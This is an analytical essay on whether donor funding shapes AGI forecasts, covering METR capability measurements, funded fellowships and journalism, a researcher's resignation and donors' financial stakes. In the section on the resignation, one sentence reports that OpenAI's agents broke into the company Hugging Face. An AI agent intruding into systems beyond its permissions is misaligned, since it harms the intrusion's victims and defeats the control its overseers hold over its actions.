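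Forecasters who do not depend on philanthropy also miss often. The State of AI Report, an annual review from an investment firm, graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That record is not directly comparable with the others because forecasters can raise their scores by choosing easier questions. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, who predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of his eight main predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong, and leaves the other four undecided.

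A fair test of the accusation would ask funded and unfunded forecasters the same questions and compare their errors. Nobody has done this. Existing results show that funded forecasters' predictions are not always too early, but they cannot rule out a smaller bias.

### Measuring what AI can do

Many of these forecasts rely on measurements by METR, which is also a funded group. Errors in METR's data could affect all of them, so it matters how METR gets its numbers and whether anyone else gets the same results.

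METR collects software tasks, records how long each takes skilled people, and gives the tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed at the short tasks and fail at the long ones. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model would succeed half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of more than three hours in METR's January 2026 table. A three-hour horizon does not mean that the model worked for three hours or could replace a programmer for an afternoon.

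Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon falls from at least 16 hours to about three hours when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. An employer who could not check the work would care more about the three-hour figure.

METR also lowered its time-horizon figures for recent models by up to 20% in March 2026, when it corrected its statistical method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. If horizons double about every four months, as several estimates suggest, a 20% cut delays the trend by five or six weeks. The correction therefore changes forecasts little, but a group trying to cause alarm could have left the higher numbers in place.

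A harder problem is that METR has nearly run out of long tasks. It calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so anyone who extrapolates further has to pick a growth rate. In the January table, horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024 but only about every 196 days since 2019. Growing from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours would take ten months at the faster rate and twenty-two at the slower one. Forecasters who want an early date can choose the faster rate, but they can also have a good reason to choose it, since it has described the past two years better.

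Britain's AI Security Institute offers a partial check because the government pays for it. It tests how well AI can carry out cyberattacks without help. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that progress on the institute's own cyber tasks was faster than the earlier trend, and put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland had independently chosen 4 and 4.5 months for METR's horizon. The cyber tests are the more valuable evidence here, since the 4.2 months comes from METR's own data. They show that rapid progress does not depend on who pays for the test, but only in one field, where AI's success is relatively easy to check.

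METR's least favourable finding about AI came from a 2025 randomised trial in which open-source developers could use AI tools on some tasks and not on others. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Critics of AI hype quoted the result widely, and it also counted against a forecast by another grantee, the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* had assumed that AI was already speeding up software research at the AI companies in early 2025, and the project later admitted that this estimate was too high. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the team explained that the scenario's very low score on this measure came mostly from correcting the starting point.

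A later METR study found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because people who found AI very useful were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. METR may be right, in which case the study understates the evidence for early forecasts. Anthropic's employees estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as fast, but self-reports are weak evidence, and these came from people who build the product. METR, a donor-funded AI safety group, produced both the slowdown trial and the later study, which are among the best reasons to doubt claims of large speedups.

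### METR's report on Anthropic

The newest evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, was published on 5 November 2026 and changed many forecasts in a few days. Over eleven weeks, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

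METR's estimate rests mainly on a combined index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

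According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees said the newest model made them twelve times as productive. This was by far the most dramatic figure METR had, but METR treated it as very weak evidence.

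Several people who supposedly stand to gain from early dates had expected a smaller speed-up than METR's findings implied. Lifland and colleagues calculated that those findings implied a speed-up of about 1.7 times due to AI alone. In August, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration either, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

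The size of the reaction gives critics something to work with, however. Lifland and colleagues called METR's report the biggest single reason for their new forecasts, and most outsiders cannot check it. METR gave up the right to publish whatever Anthropic considered confidential, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Jessica Taylor warned in 2019 about forecasts that depend on secret reasons. Here the secrecy was the company's decision, but readers are in the same position. METR does not take payment from the companies it studies, though it does accept access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*

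People who find the report convincing still disagree about how much to change their forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks AI that can fully replace AI researchers is less than 50% likely in 2027, and worries that some people are overreacting. One test of whether an update is honest or motivated is whether the same forecasters move as far when the news is disappointing. The AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of AI's usefulness after METR's slowdown trial, and its forecast dates got later during 2025. But it has never had to respond to a disappointing report as thorough as this one.

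### From benchmarks to AGI

All the forecasts that have resolved so far concern what AI can do on particular tasks or how much companies earn from it, and none of them settles when AGI will arrive. Forecasters who agree about the tasks can still disagree widely about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, but do not expect AGI until 2047. The experts expect the first in 2030 and AGI in 2050. In early 2026, Kokotajlo expected only about a year to pass between full automation of coding and superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two.

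The comparison is rough, because an automated coder would have to do far more than complete eight-hour tasks. But most of the disagreement is clearly about what happens after AI gets good at programming, which no benchmark has tested yet. A critic can accept every recent measurement and still think the funded forecasts are decades too early. For the same reason, a good record of predicting benchmark results in 2026 would only modestly support a forecast of AGI in 2028.

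The evidence will get better soon, because Lifland and colleagues have committed to a forecast that AI able to replace human researchers will arrive in 2027. The forecast is conditional on the companies not slowing down, so if they do slow down and such AI has not arrived by the end of 2027, the team could say that its forecast never applied. The team would be much easier to hold to the date if it said now how large a slowdown would cancel the forecast.

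## How funded warnings reach the press and government

A forecast like the one in *AI 2027* affects policy only if legislators, journalists or voters hear about it. Critics who say donors pay to spread such forecasts usually point to a fellowship that puts advisers in Congress, a nonprofit that pays reporters' salaries, and the publicity around Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Donors' money or contacts clearly helped in all three cases, but the messages were seldom about when AGI will arrive.

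### Advisers in Congress

In 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon the year before and paid for the first group of fellows. The three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay fellows' salaries while they work in government.

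Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. He thought fellows should not work on issues where their funder wants particular policies, or draft laws that could benefit its backers. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. These objections would apply even if the fellows gave excellent advice.

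Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said that it took no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. However, in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. An advertisement like this could attract people who worry about catastrophe even if Horizon never rejected anyone for lacking that worry.

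Both men also pointed out that other groups, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, pay for congressional fellows. Horizon's method is therefore not unusual, but Stretton objects to the funder's interests.

It is hard to tell what the fellows changed. Senator Todd Young's office said that its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and the fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on a computer chip law. Senator Richard Blumenthal wanted to require companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI, and his spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the plan. A critic could look for an effect by comparing offices that had fellows with similar offices that did not, but senators who accept an AI fellow may already be more worried about AI than their colleagues.

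The path from a grant to a senator is clearer in the case of RAND, a think tank that received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI. That month a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, circulated a licensing plan that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff members. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the plan was unfinished and that the year's grants had not affected its recommendations. In September Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risks. Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests that he was already frightened.

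Politico's account covers catastrophe and licensing but gives no date for AGI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's proposed AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would deal with AI once and then lose interest. If so, an early focus on catastrophe could deprive the ethics scholars of their chance at a law on present harms, whether or not anyone had exaggerated how near AGI is.

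### Reporters on donors' salaries

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, founded in 2022, pays early-career reporters to cover AI for about nine months at news organisations such as Bloomberg, *Time* and the *Guardian*. It had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. It also funds individual stories and publishes the AI newsletter Transformer.

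Coefficient Giving is Tarbell's largest donor. It has awarded Tarbell $23.1 million since 2023, including $16.8 million in February 2026, according to *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, an article in the partisan newsletter amuse on X that cites Manifund's records. The February grant is larger than the $11.8 million Open Philanthropy gave to the YouTube channels Kurzgesagt and Rational Animations, but less than 2% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI in 2026.

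Tarbell says it never directs coverage. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media said the same, and that fellows answer to their hosts' editors. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) promises that funders will not choose or review articles, and that the newsletter will tell readers when an article is about a funder.

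These rules make it hard for a donor to alter an article, but they do not cover who gets to write one. A panel judges applications for story grants, and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile article named after the average grant per story, calls choosing who gets funded a form of editorial power. Alexander Muse, who writes amuse on X, says Tarbell rejected him and every journalist he knew who was favourable or neutral towards AI. He does not say how many applied or what they proposed, and most applicants for generous grants probably fail. Still, choosing reporters could skew coverage, just as choosing researchers could skew a field's forecasts.

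The best evidence that the Tarbell Center wants to change beliefs about timing is its 2025 fundraising appeal. In it, Tarbell wrote that advanced AI could arrive in 5 to 20 years, and listed journalists' doubts that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years among the reasons newsrooms do not cover AI urgently enough. But the belief it wants journalists to take seriously is mild. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose dates are among the latest, think AGI *could* arrive by 2045. Transformer's staff claim no particular timeframe and say only that the chance in the coming decades is large enough to matter.

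The fellows have written mostly about subjects other than imminent AGI. The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found frequent coverage of AI safety and regulation, with stories about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, biased models and the energy that data centres use. Most of these stories concern harms from AI systems already in use. Some of the donors whom ethics scholars accuse of drawing attention away from present harms are therefore paying reporters to cover them. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) reports that Tarbell invited applications in June 2026 for story grants on subjects including jobs, military AI and China. AGI forecasts were not on the list, although a story about them might qualify as an explainer.

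The Examiner did not compare the fellows' articles with those of other reporters at the same outlets, so its review cannot show that Tarbell changed the coverage. Suppose newsrooms that take a fellow increase their articles treating AGI as near from 10 to 16 a month, while similar newsrooms without a fellow go from 10 to 14. The fellowship would then explain about two of the six extra articles. Researchers could make this comparison with real articles, because newsrooms took their first fellows in different years.

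Funding might also make coverage more accurate. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, wrote that its journalists read his papers, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than other journalists he had dealt with. He is a supporter describing his own experience, but a reporter who reads the research is probably less likely to repeat an exaggerated forecast.

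Tarbell has faced two public disputes over its funders' interests. In one, in 2025, an NBC News reporter on its fellowship revealed that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, funds Tarbell. OpenAI complained about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting, and NBC added a disclosure. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, said that OpenAI was trying to discredit the journalism instead of addressing its findings. Even if the story was accurate, readers could still deserve to know who paid for it. The same applies to industry money, such as the $2.5 million in cash that OpenAI and Microsoft each pledged to an AI programme at American newspapers (Nieman Lab, 2024).

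The second dispute concerned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who resigned in November 2026 after admitting an affair with a woman whom newspapers had linked to Chinese intelligence. Some officials thought the evidence circumstantial, and Nvidia reinstated him that month. Transformer's editor had called for him to go, and amuse on X counted seven of Tarbell's 24 fellows with bylines or credits on the story within four days. Tarbell had also given $480,000 to a podcast that spent five of its first 11 episodes on the story, according to Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026). But *The New York Times* broke the story without any Tarbell fellows, and one would expect AI reporters to cover the resignation of the head of one of the industry's most important companies. The story was about spying and chip exports, so we can learn little from it about AGI forecasts.

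YouTube channels can reach viewers without a newsroom's approval. Kurzgesagt makes videos about many areas of science, so it would be wrong to count its whole grant as spending on AI warnings. View counts do not show whether a video persuaded anyone. A researcher could test this by showing a video to a random half of a group, then asking everyone when they expect AGI and, separately, how dangerous they think it will be.

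### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had quit. He wrote that his former colleagues "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Stanford Review and an earlier article in amuse on X reconstruct what happened next. Both are hostile to the people involved, but they agree on roughly the first 15 minutes.

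| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:46 pm | *The Wall Street Journal* publishes its story |
| 8:04 pm | Coxon posts his thread |
| By 8:19 pm | Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project share it |
| About 8:31 pm | A Coefficient Giving employee who works on AI safety shares it |
| 9:27 pm | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backs the warning |
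| Next morning | Senator Bernie Sanders cites Coxon in support of a bill he had announced days earlier |

The Stanford Review infers a "premeditated media run" from the 18-minute gap, the quick reposts and the advocates' funding. Coxon's account was less than a week old and had no followers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025 and is a main supporter of the AI Futures Project. Sacks argued on the *All-In* podcast that an existing advocacy network, rather than curious strangers, had spread the message to the public.

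The evidence that Coxon briefed people beforehand is strong. Gizmodo reports that he gave the *Journal* an exclusive before he posted. In the newspaper's later profile, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he said he made the decision alone and only then asked friends and AI safety advocates for advice. They soon helped spread his warning. Sacks is therefore right that a network helped, although people with news often arrange an exclusive and tell their friends.

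No document found so far shows central direction, meaning that donors, or groups they fund, decided that Coxon should resign or told him what to say. Muse, who largely agrees with Sacks, concedes that there is no evidence of Tallinn directing a post. Coxon told the Fox News presenter Bret Baier that he had worked with no one. That is hard to reconcile with his account of seeking advice, unless he meant only that he decided to resign on his own.

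The timing does not settle whether Coxon acted on his own or on instructions, because he could have briefed a newspaper and alerted the same advocates in either case. If the 18-minute gap and the quick reposts are equally likely either way, they are not evidence for either explanation. The advocates could also have learned of the resignation from the *Journal*, whose story was already online. Messages between Coxon and the funded groups from before 8 September would be much better evidence.

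Sacks also suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already planning to leave. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Goertzel describes him as a "long-time AGI doomer" who entered the industry and then chose his moment. Goertzel cites a 2021 fellowship at a London college for political technology and a 2022 scholarship from Good Ventures of about $20,000, a figure he calls "online gossip". Coxon did encounter these ideas early, when he came across *Superintelligence* at school. But he then spent about three years training AI models and stayed when a friend urged him to leave because the work might be dangerous, which would be odd for someone sent to raise the alarm. He also left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

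The Stanford Review treats the resignation as one step in a campaign that began after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Encode AI did support an open letter in late July in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the American government to help slow down automated AI development. But the break-in was real, and it gave people a reason for alarm that did not depend on donor funding.

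Coxon's warning comes closer to an AGI forecast than most of Tarbell's or Horizon's work, since an AI that might kill everyone by 2030 would have to exist by then. But he described this only as a possibility and didn't say how likely it was. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Fortune (2026). Someone could accept that estimate and still think that AGI will probably arrive after 2036. Coxon published no new evidence about the pace of AI, and another Fortune article (2026) criticised him for offering no emails or specific examples.

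His thread had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Donors were already funding AI safety groups in 2024, so the existence of a funded network alone cannot explain the difference. A critic could reply that the network had much more money by 2026. Lichtenberg suggests that opposition to data centres had made Americans more receptive to bad news about AI. He also describes an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for people finding a claim more believable because they keep hearing it. A few early reposts can start a cascade, so Calvin, Wildeford and Kokotajlo may have mattered more than their small number suggests.

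### What Sacks's poll can show

Sacks cites a poll as evidence that donors changed public opinion. The share of people who thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms was 44 points higher in China than in the United States. That gap would measure the effect of "propaganda money" only if Americans would otherwise have answered as Chinese people did. China's government promotes AI and controls the press, and it dismissed the American executives' warnings in September as "fearmongering", so the Chinese figure is a poor guide to what people think when nobody is trying to influence them. A fairer comparison would use countries with a free press and little of this philanthropy.

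The question was also broad, since an American who fears for her job could answer that the harms are greater without having a view on when AGI will arrive.

Polls that track American opinion over time are more useful. Lichtenberg cites some in which opinion on data centres went from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. In a later survey, 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity rates. Nearby construction and fear of higher bills could explain much of this, though donors may have contributed, since Tarbell's fellows wrote about data centres' energy use. These polls cannot separate the two causes, and they include no question about when AGI will arrive.

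Proof that donors had changed people's minds would not show whether the message was accurate. Lichtenberg notes that an availability cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one. If a funded video moved a viewer's estimate of when AGI will arrive from 2060 to 2035, the grant would have influenced her, but her new estimate might be more or less accurate than the old one.

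## Whether funders and grantees gain from the belief

Even if funded warnings persuade people, the accusation holds only if those who paid for the warnings or wrote them benefit. Donors give money away, so they could profit only through something else they own, such as shares in an AI company. Grantees have a more obvious reason to want the concern to last, because they rely on grants for their income.

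### The donors' shares

Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic in 2021, when it raised $124 million in a round that Tallinn led, according to the company's announcement. Moskovitz's wife, Cari Tuna, says in Forbes India's *Change agents* that this was before anyone could be sure such companies would make money. By November 2025 the couple's stake was worth an estimated $500 million. They had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle early that year to direct any large return to philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They own no part of OpenAI. It is less clear what Tallinn has done with his shares.

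Moskovitz had already promised in 2023 to put all his returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, told the article's reporter it was "misguided" to think that "pecuniary interests" motivated the organisation, its funders or its grantees. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while startups with weaker systems could ignore them. But Venkatasubramanian, who had worked on the AI Bill of Rights, thought that limits on who may do "risky" work would favour the leading companies. Anthropic's Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023.

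The figures support Levine's point about the money. Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, most of it probably from the couple. That is about twice what their Anthropic stake was worth a year earlier. Anthropic's valuation has since risen from $380 billion in February to $1.5 trillion when it went public in November, so the stake may now be worth about $2 billion. Even then, about two years of grants at this rate would cost as much as the whole stake, and someone who wanted to get rich from Anthropic would have kept the shares and not made the grants.

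Funders also have personal ties to AI companies, which are harder to give up than investments. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and was once the roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board in 2023 while he worked on Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, though Levine said he had no financial interest in the company. Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, the year before Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. These ties might make a funder slow to criticise the companies, but they give it no obvious reason to want forecasts that AGI will arrive soon.

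Donors' pride is also at stake, because it would be uncomfortable to learn, after ten years of paying for AI safety, that AGI was a distant prospect. But Moskovitz and Tuna would still be major philanthropists if they never made another AI grant. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reports that Coefficient and the couple's foundation will give $4.5 billion over three years to programmes recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cheap ways to save lives.

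### Shares for malaria nets

Coefficient also invests in companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, although grants remain its main tool. On 22 October 2026 it announced that by default it would immediately donate all the shares from these investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that Coefficient wants its work on AI policy to be "credibly independent". According to Manifund, Coefficient expects to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars in this way by the end of 2027, though nobody knows what the shares will eventually sell for.

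Suppose Coefficient invests $20 million in a company that tests AI systems, and also funds a think tank that wants to make such tests compulsory. If Coefficient kept its shares and they doubled in value after a law requiring the tests passed, it would be $20 million richer. Under the new policy, that gain pays for bed nets, which removes the most direct conflict of interest.

A weaker conflict remains, because Coefficient was already paying for nets. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced a $212 million grant to the same charity, and the commitments Reid describes include $2 billion for malaria in 2027 and 2028. If the charity made $40 million from the shares, Coefficient could give it $40 million less and spend the difference on something else. A promise not to do this would remove the conflict. The policy also applies only "by default", which allows exceptions, and it covers new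 investments, not the older stake in Anthropic.

The most serious remaining problem may be Coefficient's future clients. Coefficient is expanding its advice service for major philanthropists, and Semafor calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives. It could depend on donors whose fortunes consist of AI shares even if it owned none itself.

### What grantees have to lose

The training organisation BlueDot Impact grew from 6 staff to 20 in the six months to October 2026 and plans to reach about 50 within a year. It has raised $71 million. If its donors decided that AGI was forty years away, many of its staff would probably need new jobs.

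Some grants pay more directly for alarm about AI. The Future of Life Institute's programme for video makers now prioritises loss of control, escalating harms from advanced AI and the industry's "race-to-replace". A video maker who concluded that AI was mostly safe would have trouble getting another grant, whatever she thought about when AGI will arrive.

The people who choose grants can gain too. Lightcone Commons adds a 5% fee to the money it distributes, and its evaluators receive two of those five percentage points. If it distributes the $45 million it expects to in its first round, the evaluators would receive $900,000, or $60,000 each if all fifteen shared it equally. The true figure is probably lower, since Lightcone charges large donors less. The evaluators include people known for their warnings about AI, and they earn more when donors give more.

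Pay in the field is comfortable, at least in the jobs that Manifund lists. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process offers engineers $250,000 to $350,000 a year and a product manager $100,000 to $150,000. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds some safety research, offers fellows $160,000. But engineers who can build AI systems could join a company that also gives them shares. One hundred-thousandth of Anthropic was worth $15 million at the November valuation, or about 43 years' pay at $350,000. Perhaps few employees own that much, and those who joined early could not have counted on such growth, but WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* predicts that many of the company's 5,300 employees will become millionaires.

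Salary therefore does little to explain why a skilled engineer would choose a safety nonprofit. It may explain more about why campaigners and community organisers stay, since few other employers want their expertise. Many people in the field also live on small, uncertain grants. BlueDot's 1,276 grants average about $7,200, and grantmaking.ai, a new funding scheme, funded 33 of 581 applications in its first round. Such competition gives applicants a reason to please funders, even though the grants won't make them rich.

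However, sounding alarmed may not have pleased the largest funder. Some people inside the movement have complained that Open Philanthropy avoided anyone who might embarrass it and discouraged people from explaining AGI's dangers bluntly to policymakers. These were impressions. One critic guessed that Redwood Research could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money, but in 2026 Coefficient gave it more than $70 million. If the complaints were even partly right, though, many grantees had a financial reason to tone down their warnings.

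### Whether an early date helps to raise money

Taylor argued that forecasts of early AGI attract money because funders feel they must pay now. Coefficient Giving's account of its own growth fits this argument. The funder wrote in September that "transformative AI may arrive soon" and that it had changed how it worked to act fast enough. An applicant who read this would have good reason to stress urgency.

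But an early date can also make slow work look pointless. Suppose a university team wants five years to develop a way of checking an AI system's goals, and the result will be useful only if it comes before AGI. A funder who puts the chance of AGI within five years at 20% sees an 80% chance that the work will be ready in time. If the team persuades the funder that the chance of AGI is 70%, the chance of being ready in time falls to 30%, and the team may lose the grant as a result. The same argument does almost no harm to a group that can test a new model in six months, and it makes that group's work look more urgent.

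The Future of Life Institute has paused its PhD fellowships while it reassesses them. The pause may be unrelated to AGI timelines, but a five-year degree is hard to justify to someone who expects AGI within two years.

A group raising money probably benefits most from predicting that AGI will arrive a few years after the grant ends, which is soon enough to be urgent but late enough for the work to matter. Coefficient's large grants to FAR.AI, BlueDot and Epoch AI each last three years, so a group seeking a similar grant now would do best with a date in the early 2030s. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace human researchers in 2027, which weakens the case for any three-year grant and means they could be embarrassingly wrong in about a year. Fundraising is therefore a poor explanation for the earliest dates, though a forecasting group has less to lose from them than a laboratory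 does because it can finish its work quickly.

### Who gave more in 2026

Manifund's funder bulletin reported in July 2026 that the growing attention to AI had mostly not attracted new donors. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time. If alarm brings in money, more new donors should have appeared.

Manifund's November estimates are largely consistent with this and imply that funding will grow by about $1.29 billion between 2025 and 2026. Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all of which date from 2019 or earlier, would account for about 65% of the increase, and the OpenAI Foundation for another 19%.

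Tallinn's giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund has hardly changed. The fund distributed $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, and he is paying for $34 million of its main round in 2026. Moskovitz's arrival explains most of the fund's growth. Tallinn has also offered $10 million to Lightcone Commons if others match it, so his total giving may have risen somewhat, but it has not surged despite three years of louder warnings.

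A few newcomers appeared in the autumn. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million over three to seven years on 14 September, six days after Coxon resigned. But in 2023 he had co-founded the foundation that will spend the money, so his interest was not new. Mercor, which runs a platform for hiring experts, promised $5 million for safety research. Nvidia promised computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years, for research in Britain. Spread evenly, that is $50 million a year, or less than 3% of Manifund's total for 2026, which excludes Nvidia's pledge.

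Counting organisations may miss some new donors. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen people, some of whom may be new donors, as may some of the wealthy people Longview advises. Promised money can also fail to appear. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund thinks this never materialised.

The loop could also involve existing donors. Coefficient pays Epoch AI to track AI's progress, and evidence of rapid progress gives Coefficient a reason to spend more, including on Epoch. This would be a problem if the measurements exaggerated the speed of progress. But Britain's government-funded institute also found rapid progress on its cyber tests. It is also sensible for a donor to give more in response to good evidence.

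### Anthropic's new fortunes

Far more money may soon come from people who build AI. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at November's stock market launch price. The company is also putting 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that the fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving.

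Anthropic's employees are less uniform than critics suggest. Brian Mittendorf, a specialist in nonprofit accounting, told Pirate Wires that the new donors were sure to use their money differently from earlier ones, and the publication expects much of it to flow through a few groups linked to effective altruism. Yet Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* says just over 60 current and former Anthropic employees have pledged a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can. That number equals about 1% of the current workforce, although people can support effective altruism without taking the pledge.

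Little of the money has arrived. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the share price could fall before then. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Daniela Amodei has spoken of disease research and shared prosperity, and the US Treasury secretary says at least one co-founder will give to a savings programme for children. But even a small share would greatly increase the field's funding. If the co-founders gave away 5% of their $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, about as much as its 2025 total.

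Some effective altruists worry that groups overseeing AI companies would then depend on wealth from those same companies. A group that tests Anthropic's models, or proposes laws to restrain it, could rely on donors whose fortunes would shrink if Anthropic did badly. The group could recognize this without anyone threatening it. The Next Web argues more broadly that the money comes from the same few companies, whether through founders, employees or company budgets.

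In one version of the objection, Anthropic shares would supply more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits within five years, and groups calling for binding limits on AI would grow more slowly than the rest. If other funding stayed at Manifund's 2026 level, the shares would have to supply about $1.2 billion a year to reach that percentage, which is only 1.1% of the co-founders' pledge. The second prediction is much less certain. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed July's open letter asking for a slowdown, so some future donors want limits that could cost them money.

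Funders can partly protect themselves from conflicts of interest. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their staff. Anthropic's founders could sell their shares before making grants, so that their giving no longer depended on the company's success.

If the objection is right, the new money would affect claims about danger more than claims about timing. A donor with Anthropic shares has little financial reason to mind a forecast of AGI by 2028, which might even make the company look more valuable, but has more reason to mind a proposal to stop training new models. A cautious grantee might therefore keep the early date and soften the recommendation, whereas Sacks accuses the donors of paying for the opposite.

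## Commercial incentives to promote or dismiss imminent AGI

Defenders of AI safety often answer the accusation by arguing that if grants can bias forecasts, so can shareholdings, and that AI companies and their investors have far more money at stake in what people believe about AGI than any nonprofit does. But commercial incentives can favor either promoting or dismissing imminent AGI. A company trying to raise money benefits if investors think AGI is near, while a company facing regulation benefits if the public thinks the dangers are remote.

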